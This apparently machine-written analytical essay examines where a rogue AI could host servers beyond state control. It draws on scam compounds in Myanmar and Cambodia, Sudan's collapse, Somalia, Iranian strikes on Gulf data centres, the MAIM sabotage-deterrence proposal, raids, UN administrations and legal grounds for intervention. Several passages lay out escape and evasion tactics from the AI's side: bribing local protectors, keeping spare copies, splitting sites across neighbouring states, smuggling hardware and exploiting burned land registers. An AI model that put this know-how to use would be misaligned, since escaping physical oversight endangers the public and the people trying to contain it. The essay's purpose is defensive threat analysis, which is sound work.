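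Yet Cambodia could also act decisively. In January 2026 it extradited Chen Zhi, founder of the conglomerate Prince Group, to China, after the United States and Britain had sanctioned the company for scamming. Other compounds seem to survive more because the government chooses not to close them than because it can't. A government that can enter a building but won't may be as useful to a rogue AI as one that has collapsed. But outsiders have a better chance of persuading a working government to act, because it can carry out the decision.

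Ordinary police can shut down a scam operation quickly when they want to. On 31 October 2026, police in Tachileik, a Myanmar border town where they do operate, searched two floors of a hotel after a report of an unauthorised online office. They arrested 83 Thais and found 40 laptops and 75 phones, according to The Thaiger's *Myanmar police arrest 83 Thais in border hotel scam raid*.

### How a rogue AI would differ

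Outsiders never treated the compounds as an emergency. Thailand sold them electricity for years, and American companies faced no penalty for serving them. Governments would presumably act faster and accept greater losses against an AI that threatened their own populations, so the Myanmar case shows only how well ordinary pressure works.

Scammers also need very little computing. At a deserted compound in south-eastern Cambodia, officials stored more than 3,700 personal computers and 11,000 phones, reports Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026). None of those machines could run a one-terabyte model by itself. If each computer drew 100 watts, however, together they would use

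3,700 × 0.1 = 370 kilowatts,

almost as much as the forty servers in the warehouse example. A compound's generators could therefore keep a small AI site running too.

Replacing the equipment would be much harder for the AI than for a scam gang. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that starting a 15-person scam operation with second-hand phones and computers would cost less than $4,000. A single new server with eight advanced AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. A raid that only interrupts a scam gang could therefore set an AI back for months if it had no other copies.

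Losing the internet should hurt scammers more than an AI that can run offline, because scammers earn nothing unless they can reach their victims. Cutting network access did not stop the scammers, so it would probably not be enough to stop an AI with its own power and premises.

The scammers don't have to hide from the militia either, because it knows their business and profits from it, and most of the victims are foreigners. A commander, like a bribed official, might turn against an AI if he learned what it was, but he might also take the rent without asking what the servers were for.

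The largest difference between the scam compounds and a rogue AI operation is the workforce. Thousands of people are hard to move unnoticed, and some escape, call for help or smuggle out records, as several did in Myanmar. An AI that needed only a few guards and technicians would give investigators far fewer witnesses. Scammers may also soon be able to replace their human workers with AI agents, Ari Redbord of the cryptocurrency analysis firm TRM Labs told AP.

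## Which powers does a collapsing state lose, and when?

The scam syndicates in Myanmar rented land that the government had not controlled for years. A rogue AI might instead run in a country whose government is still losing control. Police there might be able to raid a warehouse in the capital one month but not the next, while police in a quieter province still work as usual.

### From an order to an officer at the door

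Sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defines a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Under a functioning state, a guard at the AI's warehouse may throw out a burglar but has to let in an officer with a warrant. If three armed groups each claim the right to give orders on his street, he will probably obey the nearest one.

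In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes "despotic power", what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone, from "infrastructural power", the capacity to carry out decisions throughout the country. He compares the absolute rulers of the past to a queen who can have anyone beheaded but has trouble reaching people who are out of her sight. A modern industrial state, he writes, can enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory. The physical checks on a rogue AI depend on infrastructural power, so a dictator gains little from being free to order any raid if the police vans have no fuel.

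Mann lists four techniques that have helped states reach into society. The table applies them to stopping a rogue AI.

| Technique | What it does for the checks | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | A judge signs, police enter, technicians copy the disks | The same few men do everything, or nobody does |
| Writing and stored records | Registers and licences connect a building with a person | Officials can't tell who owns the warehouse |
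| Money | Guards, inspectors and power crews get their wages | Officials stay at home or live on bribes |
| Fast messages and transport | Orders and officers arrive while the AI is still there | The address reaches the police a week late |

In a slow decline, a shortage of money probably matters first. Unpaid officials are cheap to bribe, so a customs post can stay open for years after it has stopped controlling what crosses the border.

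### War, collapse and a change of rulers

A state at war can still use all four techniques. Ukraine's police kept making arrests throughout the Russian invasion, and its power crews kept repairing and switching lines. But police who want to raid a suspicious warehouse have to compete with the front for officers, vehicles and fuel.

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The European Union asylum agency's *Rule of law and administration of justice* cites an analyst who said the Central Reserve Police, a militarised police unit, takes control of areas after the army has cleared them. Estimates from 2017 put the unit's size at about 80,000 members. Sudan's police were also responsible for customs, civil defence and civil registration, so a government that sends them to hold these areas may weaken several checks at once.

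In a collapse, by contrast, nobody can give officials an order that they will carry out. A collapsed state can no longer pay, command or protect its officials in most of its territory. A weak state still has working infrastructure and officials, but its enforcement of the law is patchy or can be bought. Parts of Sudan have come close to collapse, while others have been at war without coming that close. The RSF set up field courts and a rudimentary military police in the areas it controlled, but according to EUAA it rarely used them.

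A government can also fall while the state keeps working. When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they told civil servants to return to work and took over the customs posts. In April 2022 they banned opium poppies, and the United Nations estimated that cultivation fell by 95 percent the following year. Foreign governments had lost their treaty partner almost overnight, but the new rulers could still give an order that farmers in distant provinces obeyed, and could presumably have sent men to a warehouse.

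### What went first in Sudan and Libya

Control of guarded stores was among the first powers lost. In late April 2023, about two weeks into Sudan's war at most, fighting in the Darfur town of El Geneina led people to break into police and prison weapon stores, according to the human rights group ACJPS. Something similar happened in Libya in 2011. *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats* (Patrick 2017) describes how criminals seized weapons from Muammar Gaddafi's arsenal and trafficked them across the Sahara, where the weapons helped arm a jihadist alliance that held part of Mali for a time.

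An evidence store that holds seized servers is probably no better guarded than a police armoury. A rogue AI that lost its servers in a lawful raid might therefore get them back soon after a war began, if its helpers knew where to look. Officials who see a war coming would do better to destroy the disks once investigators have finished with them.

The state next lost its courts, police stations and records, town by town over months. RSF fighters occupied police offices in Khartoum, damaged the plant that made passports, and attacked courts and the Attorney General's offices. EUAA cites reports that court records and land registers burned in El Geneina, Nyala and Zalingei, and the courts had no digital copies. Even an investigator who was still employed in one of those towns could no longer look up who owned a suspicious building.

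Meanwhile, the government's legal powers grew. A state of emergency in several regions let joint security forces, military intelligence and police carry out law enforcement. A 2024 law let intelligence officers search, detain people and seize assets, and gave them immunity from prosecution. Sudanese intelligence officers therefore had more legal authority to seize a server than before the war but could safely reach fewer buildings, which in Mann's terms is a rise in despotic power and a fall in infrastructural power.

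### Who held the switch

The power to cut communications passed from the state to the RSF. By February 2024 the RSF controlled most of Khartoum, including the telephone companies' headquarters. Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) cites four industry sources who said that the group began shutting down the networks on 5 February and finished two days later. The same sources said its soldiers had threatened to do this unless engineers restored service in Darfur. An account in Sudan Tribune says the RSF switched off the generators. An RSF source denied that the group was responsible.

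The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say* cites two other sources who said the RSF could shut down the networks without permanently damaging them. Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) cites a finding by the campaign group Access Now that the army and the RSF had each shut down the internet in areas the other controlled.

A blackout like this would cut off a rogue AI's ground connection as surely as a regulator's order would. But the men who controlled the network were bargaining over Darfur, and outsiders who wanted one building disconnected would have had to bargain with them too. The blackout also stopped the phone calls and payments that an investigation needs.

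The government did better where it still held territory. State-owned Sudani began restoring its network on 12 February, and Reuters reported that users in army-controlled Port Sudan and the neighbouring states reconnected first. The army-led government also kept the country's main seaport, in Port Sudan, but lost much of the land border in the west.

These cases support a rough order of loss.

| What the state loses | When | What goes with it |
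|---|---|---|
| Guarded stores | Within days or weeks of heavy fighting | Custody of seized servers |
| Police stations, courts and records | Over months, one town at a time | Searches, arrests and inspections |
| Control of networks and generators | When another force takes the equipment | The choice of whom to disconnect |
| Customs | Remote land borders early, the main port late | Checks on imported goods |
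| Legal authority | Last, sometimes only in exile | Formal consent to foreign help |

The row on customs is partly an inference from who held which territory. The order of losses also comes mainly from one war, in Sudan, which began suddenly in the capital. A state that runs out of money over ten years may lose its honest officials long before its buildings. It may keep every police station open while its officers sell their services. In Sudan, when a power was lost depended more on location than on the kind of power. The state still functioned in Port Sudan after it had stopped functioning in El Geneina.

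Some services can also outlive the state. After Somalia's central government fell in 1991, private companies built mobile networks and money-transfer businesses without one. International Crisis Group's *State building or terrorist vacuum?* describes Islamic organisations restoring schools and health care there, and sharia courts providing security in some areas. Such a court might have been able to order a search of a building in its district.

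### Why an AI might avoid a collapsed state

Collapse also destroys much of what a rogue AI needs, and this may protect the world better than any police force would. An AI needs electricity, a fast connection, cooling, spare parts, technicians who turn up for work and a way to pay people. Few of these are reliable in a war. Sudan Tribune cites estimates of more than $120 billion in damage to Sudan's infrastructure, including the destruction of power plants, roads, bridges and airports. A telecoms official blamed the long outage in Darfur on a lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions, and an AI's technicians would face both.

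Even paying a guard becomes expensive. During the 2024 blackout, people in parts of Khartoum paid a commission of up to 30 percent to turn a bank transfer into cash, according to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*. To hand a guard $300 after such a deduction, an employer has to send

300 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $429.

Research on terrorists and criminals supports this. Ken Menkhaus, a Somalia specialist at Davidson College, argued in 2003 that terrorists generally do better in badly governed states than in ungoverned ones. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials expected al-Qaeda to regroup in Somalia and came close to bombing suspected camps there, but closer investigation found none.

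Menkhaus explains why Somalia was less attractive to terrorists than it looked. Few foreigners lived there, so everybody noticed a new one. Kidnappers and extortionists threatened terrorists as much as they threatened aid workers. A foreigner needed local partners, who drew him into their feuds and could sell him to his enemies. Foreign commandos could also enter with few political consequences, since there was no government to object.

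Neighboring Kenya offered terrorists banks, airports, crowds of foreigners and police who took bribes. Its government was too weak to catch many of them but strong enough to make a foreign raid embarrassing. Menkhaus points to suspects in the 2002 attack on a hotel near Mombasa who escaped from police custody. Many people believed they had probably paid to get out.

Al-Qaeda's own papers support him. *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, a study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, analyses 27 captured documents, most of them from 1992 to 1994. In February 1993 the first of twelve senior members left Pakistan for Somalia through Nairobi. Al-Qaeda was looking for a replacement for its bases in Afghanistan, and it set up three training camps with a Somali militant group.

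Over about 18 months in Somalia, al-Qaeda struggled with extortion, clan conflicts it didn't understand, long supply lines and a shortage of money. It was so frustrated with clan leaders that it listed attacking them as its second priority, after expelling Western forces. The infrastructure around one camp, at Lu'uq, was so poor that the area was almost useless militarily. In Kenya, by contrast, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassy in 1998 and was still attacking Western targets in 2002.

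Patrick (2006) argues in *Weak States and Global Threats* that smugglers and fraudsters want profit more than safety from the police, and that they too need telephones, transport and banks to make it. This helps explain why organised crime flourished in South Africa and Nigeria but not in Togo. He found money laundering mainly in offshore centres and in rich or middle-income countries, because most weak and failing states lack the banks for it. Cybercrime, the activity most similar to a rogue AI's, also had no obvious link with state weakness.

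### How far the Somali evidence goes

The evidence is thinner than the number of publications suggests, because much of the argument about terrorists rests on al-Qaeda's failure in Somalia in the early 1990s. Patrick takes his point about terrorists and collapsed states from Menkhaus and others, and his 2017 essay supports it with al-Qaeda's complaints from Somalia at that time. The West Point study examines the same episode.

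Menkhaus's most vivid example is also weaker than it first seemed. In March 2003, a combination of local, Kenyan and American forces caught Suleiman Abdalla, a suspect in the embassy bombings who co-owned a hotel in Mogadishu, although the city had no functional police. He was rumoured to have been betrayed by a rival sub-clan or by his business partner, who supposedly wanted the whole hotel. The prisoner appears to have been Suleiman Abdullah Salim, a Tanzanian whom the United States released without charge in 2008. His capture is still evidence that a foreigner in a collapsed state is easy to betray, but it doesn't show that terrorists are. It also suggests that a reward for rogue AI sites would bring in some innocent people's computers.

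Other evidence points the opposite way. Menkhaus writes that Suleiman had lived undisturbed in Mogadishu for more than four years. International Crisis Group says that a small network of extremists in Somalia helped al-Qaeda with the embassy bombings, the hotel attack and an attempt to shoot down an airliner. The Somali movement al-Shabab later grew strong enough to threaten the transitional government, and in 2010 it claimed responsibility for bombings in Uganda (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Its members were mostly Somalis, who didn't stand out and had clans of their own.

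A rogue AI could avoid the foreigner's problem by hiring only local people, but betrayal would be harder to avoid. A militia commander who learned what the servers were worth might sell them instead of guarding them. Like the scam bosses in Myanmar, the AI would have to keep paying its protectors, and offer them more than they could get from a single sale.

### One server in a shed

The argument from ruined infrastructure is strongest against large sites. A 20-megawatt data centre in a collapsed state would need its own power plant, tanker convoys and a small army. One 10-kilowatt server needs none of these. In a hot country it also needs cooling. If the air conditioner uses a third as much electricity as the server, the 50 kilowatts of solar panels calculated earlier grow to

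50 × 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 67 kilowatts,

which is still within reach of a large farm. Dust, broken fans and thieves would probably cause more trouble than electricity.

A satellite dish can replace the missing fibre. Starlink terminals spread in Sudan during the blackout, despite a government order against them. They would be slow for an AI that wanted to escape, however. If a terminal uploads 20 million bits per second, sending a one-terabyte model takes

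8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 400,000 seconds,

or more than four and a half days, compared with 13 minutes on a fast cable. The satellite company could also notice the traffic and cut it off, though it couldn't stop a helper from driving away with a disk.

Computing can work in such places. Virunga National Park in eastern Congo, where many armed groups operate, has mined bitcoin since 2020 in shipping containers next to its own small hydroelectric plant. But Virunga is a public institution with hundreds of armed rangers and a well-known director. A rogue AI would have to find comparable protection without revealing its identity.

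A collapsed state can suit activities that need land or people more than computers. Patrick gives the examples of opium in Afghanistan and piracy off Somalia. A rogue AI might use such a state to store drones, train fighters or keep an inactive spare copy of itself. A collapsed state is less suitable for a laboratory handling dangerous pathogens, which needs clean water, steady refrigeration, imported supplies and trained staff.

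Collapsed territory is also useful for moving goods. Menkhaus found that terrorists used Somalia mainly as a transit station. Merchants were already landing consumer goods on the beaches near Mogadishu and trucking them into Kenya, so an extra crate attracted no attention, and almost any trader would carry it for a fee without asking questions. Menkhaus therefore recommended watching the beach ports and border crossings instead of searching for camps.

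A rogue AI could use the same routes to split its operation, keeping its servers in a weak state with a working grid and bringing in restricted equipment through the collapsed state next door. The weak state's police could still raid the servers, but customs officers at its main port would never have seen the equipment. Collapse in one country thus makes procurement harder to block in its neighbours, even if no AI runs a computer in the collapsed country.

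### What comes back, and what has moved in

Recovery in Sudan began when the army recaptured Khartoum in the spring of 2025. Late that year, the government set up a commission to find the graves that residents had dug in yards and streets during the fighting. According to The National's *Unearthing the pain* (2026), the next step involved police, forensic experts and prosecutors. Searching a warehouse full of servers would require people with the same skills, but those in Khartoum had to find the city's dead first.

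Networks can return much faster than courts. Sudani was reconnecting customers within a week of the blackout, and unconfirmed reports said another company, Zain, was about to resume service from a new data centre in Port Sudan. Prosecutors have tried to recover data from the conflict areas, but they can't retrieve burnt court files or paper registers that nobody had copied. A rogue AI could therefore get back its fast connection, and perhaps its electricity, well before anyone could look up who owned its building.

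Menkhaus expected this gap to be long, because rebuilding a collapsed state's ability to govern and police can take a decade or two of steady assistance, even in good conditions. During that time the country becomes a weak state, with a sovereign government that foreigners hesitate to offend and police who can't yet control its territory. He argues that terrorists prefer this kind of country, so successful aid may make it more dangerous for a time. A rogue AI might survive the collapse on one server and expand when the grid came back.

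Warlords and smugglers profit from disorder and do not want the police to return. Menkhaus describes local authorities who pretend to cooperate with foreign training programmes but have no intention of letting them work. In *Somalia*, Menkhaus (2004) found that Somali business leaders had come to favour the rule of law but not a revived central state. A businessman who had rented land to the AI would have another reason not to want one.

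A site set up during the collapse could keep many of its advantages once the state recovers. If the land register has burned, a front company can claim that it always owned the plot, and a neighbour may have no document to prove otherwise. The AI's helpers can apply for new identity papers when civil registration reopens. Equipment that crossed an unguarded border has no customs file, but neither do most legitimate imports from those years, so a missing file isn't evidence of wrongdoing. After five years of paying wages, the company may be the largest employer in the district and have friends in the new local government.

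Reopening offices also gives officials a chance to inspect companies' sites. A company must apply for a land title, a business licence or a connection to the restored grid, and someone can visit the site before approving the application. Grid applications are the most useful for this because a technician has to visit anyway to measure the load. The technician needs to be able to recognise a row of servers and report it to someone who still has a vehicle and fuel.

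## Can another state or an armed group act in its place?

When no local official is left to visit a building full of servers, a foreign air force could still bomb it, commandos could raid it, the United Nations could send its own police, or the militia that holds the district could force its way in. Unlike a cloud or satellite company, each of these can physically reach a server that is offline. They differ in how long they can stay and what they bring back.

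### Three Amazon sites in the Gulf

Iran's attacks of March 2026 are the clearest evidence of what bombing does to computers. On 1 March, drones hit a second Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates, besides the one that caught fire, and damaged a third site, in Bahrain, by exploding nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. A zone is one or more data centres, and customers can spread their work over several zones so that one failure doesn't stop everything.

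Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. He adds that an attacker can disable a large site without hitting the server halls, because the site can't run without its cooling units and generators, which stand in the open.

The strikes did lasting damage. In September 2026 Amazon said it could not recover any data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Damage like this would achieve the aim of a government that wanted to stop one known set of machines.

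But Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon began advising its Bahrain customers to move after the first zone was hit in March, and that most had left before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable. A rogue AI with a fast connection could move in minutes rather than the weeks those companies took. The attacks also warned others, and Reuters reports that the UAE is considering spreading out the buildings of a major AI project and putting some of them underground.

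### What a bomb leaves behind

Amazon said it had tried every option for restoring the lost data. An air strike on a rogue AI could likewise destroy its payment records and the addresses of its other copies, which investigators would want. Guards killed in the strike could not tell investigators who hired them, and the survivors would have left before anyone arrived to question them. Nobody would be protecting the site, so someone helping the AI could take an intact disk that night. From the air, the attackers would see a burnt roof and could not be sure that the AI had been under it.

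The loss of evidence matters most when there are several copies. Suppose a rogue AI has five sites and a foreign government knows of four. Bombing all four leaves one, and the government has no new information about where it is. If soldiers captured the four sites instead, and each had a 40 percent chance of holding a record that led to the fifth, the chance of finding it would be

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 percent.

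The real chance would be lower if the AI kept equally careful records everywhere, because the four captures would then tend to succeed or fail together. Bombing still makes sense if the AI is about to do something catastrophic and nobody can reach the building in time.

### Thailand bombs O'Smach, then stays

An attack from outside can produce evidence if soldiers enter the site after the bombing, as Thailand's fight with Cambodia shows. In December 2025, during renewed border clashes, Thai forces hit at least six Cambodian casino and hotel complexes linked to online scams, according to *From Fraud to the Frontlines*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Star's *Thailand says Cambodia border fight is also a war on scammers* (2025) reports that a Thai military division called the strikes a "war against the scam army". The army also said that Cambodian troops were using the buildings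 as bases. Cambodia denied this, and Loughlin (2025) notes that the Thai military had provided no evidence.

The largest known target was at O'Smach, where Thai intelligence estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 foreigners had worked, according to Soha's *Khám phá sào huyệt lừa đảo tại Campuchia* (2026). Shelling at the O'Smach Resort killed a security guard and wounded at least five others. Witnesses cited by CSIS said foreign workers were not allowed to leave and had to keep working while explosions shook their building. A rogue AI's deceived helpers could be in the same position.

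Thai soldiers then occupied the site and found 871 SIM cards, dozens of smartphones, scripts for scam conversations and long lists of apparent potential victims (McPherson and Pookasook, 2026, *Cambodian scam compound yields trove of fraud evidence, Thai military says*). In February, FBI officers and military attachés from 20 countries inspected the border area with the Thai army (The Nation, 2026, *FBI, foreign attachés inspect O'Smach scam hub with Thai Army*). By then the scammers had fled, leaving their belongings behind.

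Thailand had to keep troops at the site to hold it. CNA's *Thai military finds fake police setups at Cambodian scam complex* reports that both armies stayed where they were under the December ceasefire, which for Thailand included a compound on Cambodian soil. The Star's *Thailand shows observers alleged O’Smach scam and military sites* (2026) reports that Thai officials were still taking observers to O'Smach on 7 September 2026. A Thai newspaper's account of a January search, The Nation's *Army and police dismantle scam ring at Chong Chom–O Smach border* (2026), placed the site in a Thai province. A host state might reasonably worry that foreign soldiers it let in to seize servers would not leave promptly.

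The operation probably had little effect on the scam industry as a whole. Loughlin expected it to push the crime into safer areas, since far more compounds are near Vietnam than near Thailand. Bloomberg's *After the raids, Asia’s billion-dollar scam trade flickers back* found smaller rural sites replacing big ones, although Cambodia's own raids also contributed to that. It also reports that the border fighting had made Thailand and Cambodia more reluctant to share information. That is a serious problem, because an outsider who bombs one site may need the host's police to find the next.

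Cambodia called the scams a pretext. CSIS suggests that the campaign also helped Thailand's prime minister before an election, which he won. A government with a border dispute could also use claims of a rogue AI as a pretext, and satellite pictures of a warehouse would not disprove them.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

Some strategists hope the threat of such attacks will deter rivals, so that states never have to carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues call their 2025 proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state will feel threatened if a rival is building a far more powerful AI, whether the rival would control it or lose control of it, and will sabotage the project before it is finished. If each side knows this, neither should try to race ahead.

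The proposed responses rise in steps:

1. spying on the developer's staff and offices;
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt anyone could prevent it, since missiles can reach any data centre above ground and building underground takes three to five times as long. They want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and they want inspections that let a state show its project is harmless.

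MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage probably only delays a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. MIRI also doubts that a foreign government could tell when to act, because AI improves gradually and researchers can make a model more capable after training.

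In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that delay is useful in itself, and that a rival that has to protect its project from sabotage has less to spend on research. They also say that advanced development is easy to attack because it needs billions of dollars of hardware in huge, hot buildings.

That last argument is sound for a government's project but weak for a rogue AI, because the forty servers in the rented warehouse need neither a huge building nor a new training run. MAIM also assumes a functioning host state that can respond to the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it may be impossible to regain control once one powerful system is loose, and their plan is mainly a way to prevent a system from getting loose.

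A sabotage regime could even help an AI system escape. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a regime needs projects secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet open enough for foreign states to monitor and sabotage them. A model trying to escape might exploit the same weaknesses those states rely on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such regime would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a dangerous project requires.

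### Forty minutes on the ground

Commandos can search a building, which a bomb can't do. In May 2011, American troops raided Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without telling Pakistan in advance. They killed him and left after about forty minutes with his computers and storage devices. The CIA later published nearly 470,000 files from them.

A raid on the warehouse would have to be more selective. A server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so forty of them weigh

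40 × 130 = 5,200 kilograms,

which is too much for a few helicopters that also have to carry the soldiers. The raiders could remove the disks, take the guards with them and blow up the rest. They could not wait for the man who delivers the diesel, or search his house across town. The Abbottabad raid also came about eight months after the CIA had found the house, and an AI might move in that time.

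Two American raids on the same day in October 2013 show how much depends on local conditions. In Tripoli, soldiers seized Abu Anas al-Libi, a suspect in the 1998 embassy bombings, from the street outside his home. In Barawe, a Somali town held by al-Shabab, commandos came under heavy fire and left without their target. Somalia's government was weaker than Libya's, but al-Shabab was ready to fight in Barawe. Days later, gunmen held Libya's prime minister for several hours, reportedly in part out of anger over the Tripoli raid. Even a successful raid can therefore weaken a government whose help outsiders will need afterwards.

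### Police under a United Nations flag

A United Nations administration comes closer to replacing a state than any other kind of outside action. In 1999 the UN took over the government of Kosovo and East Timor, where its missions could make laws, appoint judges, run customs posts and arrest people. An administration like this could carry out all five physical checks on a rogue AI, and could still have an officer guarding the stored evidence a year later.

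An outside administration takes time to build. The Security Council created the Kosovo mission in June 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw its forces. Six months later, fewer than half of the roughly 4,700 planned UN police officers had arrived, and NATO soldiers were doing much of the policing. Some local judges favoured their own ethnic group, so the UN began bringing in foreign judges in February 2000. The UN never had complete control. Riots killed 19 people in March 2004, even though thousands of NATO troops were still there.

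Soldiers reached East Timor much faster. Militias backed by the Indonesian army had burned much of the territory after its people voted for independence. The Security Council authorised an Australian-led force on 15 September 1999, and the first troops landed five days later. They could arrive so quickly because Australia was close and had already prepared, and because Indonesia had consented under heavy pressure. A UN administration then governed the territory until independence in May 2002.

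Special courts in East Timor convicted 84 people for the violence of 1999. Prosecutors also charged more than 300 others who stayed out of reach, most of them in Indonesia. Even an administration that runs a whole territory has no police powers beyond its border, and a rogue AI's organisers could escape across it too. The new country's police force broke apart in 2006, and foreign troops and police had to return.

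Both territories were small. At its peak NATO had about 50,000 soldiers in Kosovo for some 2 million people, or one for every 40. The same ratio in Sudan, with about 50 million people, would require

50,000,000 ÷ 40 = 1,250,000 soldiers.

No coalition would send that many. Outsiders might run one port city, but the AI's helpers could then move the servers to the next one by lorry.

### Arrested at sea, tried in Kenya

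Outsiders fighting Somali piracy used other countries' courts instead of setting up their own. In June 2008 the Security Council allowed foreign navies to enter Somali waters, with the consent of Somalia's transitional government. The European Union's naval force began work that December. Kenya and Seychelles agreed to prosecute suspects the navies brought in, and each tried more than a hundred.

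Attacks by Somali pirates fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, by the International Maritime Bureau's count. Foreign navies contributed to the fall, but so did the armed guards that shipping companies had put on their vessels. In January 2011 Jack Lang, the UN's adviser on piracy, reported that navies were releasing more than nine in ten of the suspects they caught without trial, often because no country would take them.

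Foreign forces fighting Somali piracy mostly stayed off the land, where the pirates' organisers lived. The Security Council allowed operations ashore from December 2008, but the EU force attacked a base on the coast only once, in May 2012, when a helicopter destroyed boats on a beach. Hijackings resumed in late 2023 after years with hardly any.

A similar arrangement could help with a rogue AI's accomplices. If commandos brought back two guards and a technician, a neighbouring country with working courts could try them, provided their actions were crimes there. Stopping the AI's deliveries at sea would be harder. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, but a freighter carrying sixty drones isn't a pirate ship, and a foreign navy normally needs permission from the freighter's country of registration to stop it.

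### Who may lawfully go in

Sovereignty keeps out foreign soldiers as well as foreign inspectors. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, so a government that wants to attack or raid the warehouse needs one of the following grounds.

| Legal ground | Who has to agree | Difficulty with a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host's recognised government | It may refuse, or leak the plan |
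| Security Council authority | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | A single permanent member can block it |
| Self-defence | Nobody in advance | It requires an armed attack, and many governments would say an imminent one is enough |

Consent is the simplest legal ground for another state to act, and even Somalia's weak transitional government could give it. Self-defence is the only ground that lets a state act alone against the host's wishes. An AI that had killed people through a cyberattack on hospitals might have committed something like the armed attack that self-defence requires, but renting a building and buying drones would not be enough.

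Some governments argue that the victim of an attack may use force in a host state that had no part in it, if the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attackers. The United States relied on this argument in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Mexico, Brazil and other states have questioned it. The International Court of Justice has not endorsed the doctrine, and in 2005 the court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence in Congo, partly because the Congolese state was not behind the rebels' attacks.

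A rogue AI in a collapsed state would be a strong case for the doctrine, since nobody could claim that the host was about to act. The case is much weaker where a working government doubts the evidence. The doctrine's supporters usually expect the victim to ask the host for help first, which takes time and could alert the AI. The state that wants to attack also decides for itself whether the host has failed, as Thailand did.

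### Does it have to be a state?

Armed groups have done the work of a police force. The United Wa State Army governs a part of Myanmar bordering China and has its own police, courts and taxes, though no country recognises it as a government. In September 2023, under Chinese pressure, it rounded up more than 1,200 people suspected of online fraud and handed them to the Chinese police within days. Bloomberg reports that armed groups in Myanmar have repatriated thousands of foreign workers from the scam trade. The Karen rebels captured 604 phones at Shunda Park, and the Taliban enforced their ban on opium.

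These cases suggest that the claim about host states is too narrow. A search or an arrest requires somebody who can enter the building, overcome the guards and hold what they find, and international recognition makes little difference to whether they can do this. For example, an unrecognised army with a power crew can cut the electricity to a warehouse, which a recognised government in exile can't do.

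Outsiders have less influence over such groups than the Wa case suggests. The Wa depend on China for trade, electricity and phone service, and few armed groups depend so heavily on a single neighbour. A commander who can sell a rogue AI's servers, or rent land to it, will want a better offer before he hands the servers over. If he asks for weapons or recognition, foreign governments may be unwilling to agree. Their own laws may also forbid them to pay a group they have listed as terrorists.

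Custody is another weakness. For years the Kurdish-led forces in north-eastern Syria guarded about 10,000 suspected Islamic State fighters, with American money and support. In January 2022 Islamic State attacked one of the prisons, and the battle lasted for days and killed hundreds of people. An armed group can keep seized disks only while it holds the town where they are stored, and a rival that captures the town may take the disks too.

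Recognition still matters for dealings across borders. A militia can't extradite a technician under a treaty, certify the buyer of a fermenter in a way that exporters accept, or give a foreign army the state's consent to enter. But a state can sometimes transfer prisoners to an unrecognised government. In 2012 Seychelles began sending convicted pirates to serve their sentences in Somaliland, which ran its own prisons although no country recognised it at the time.

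In a divided country, outsiders who want to seize the warehouse may therefore need two agreements, one with the recognised minister and one with the commander whose men control the road. Either may refuse if the outsiders talk to the other.
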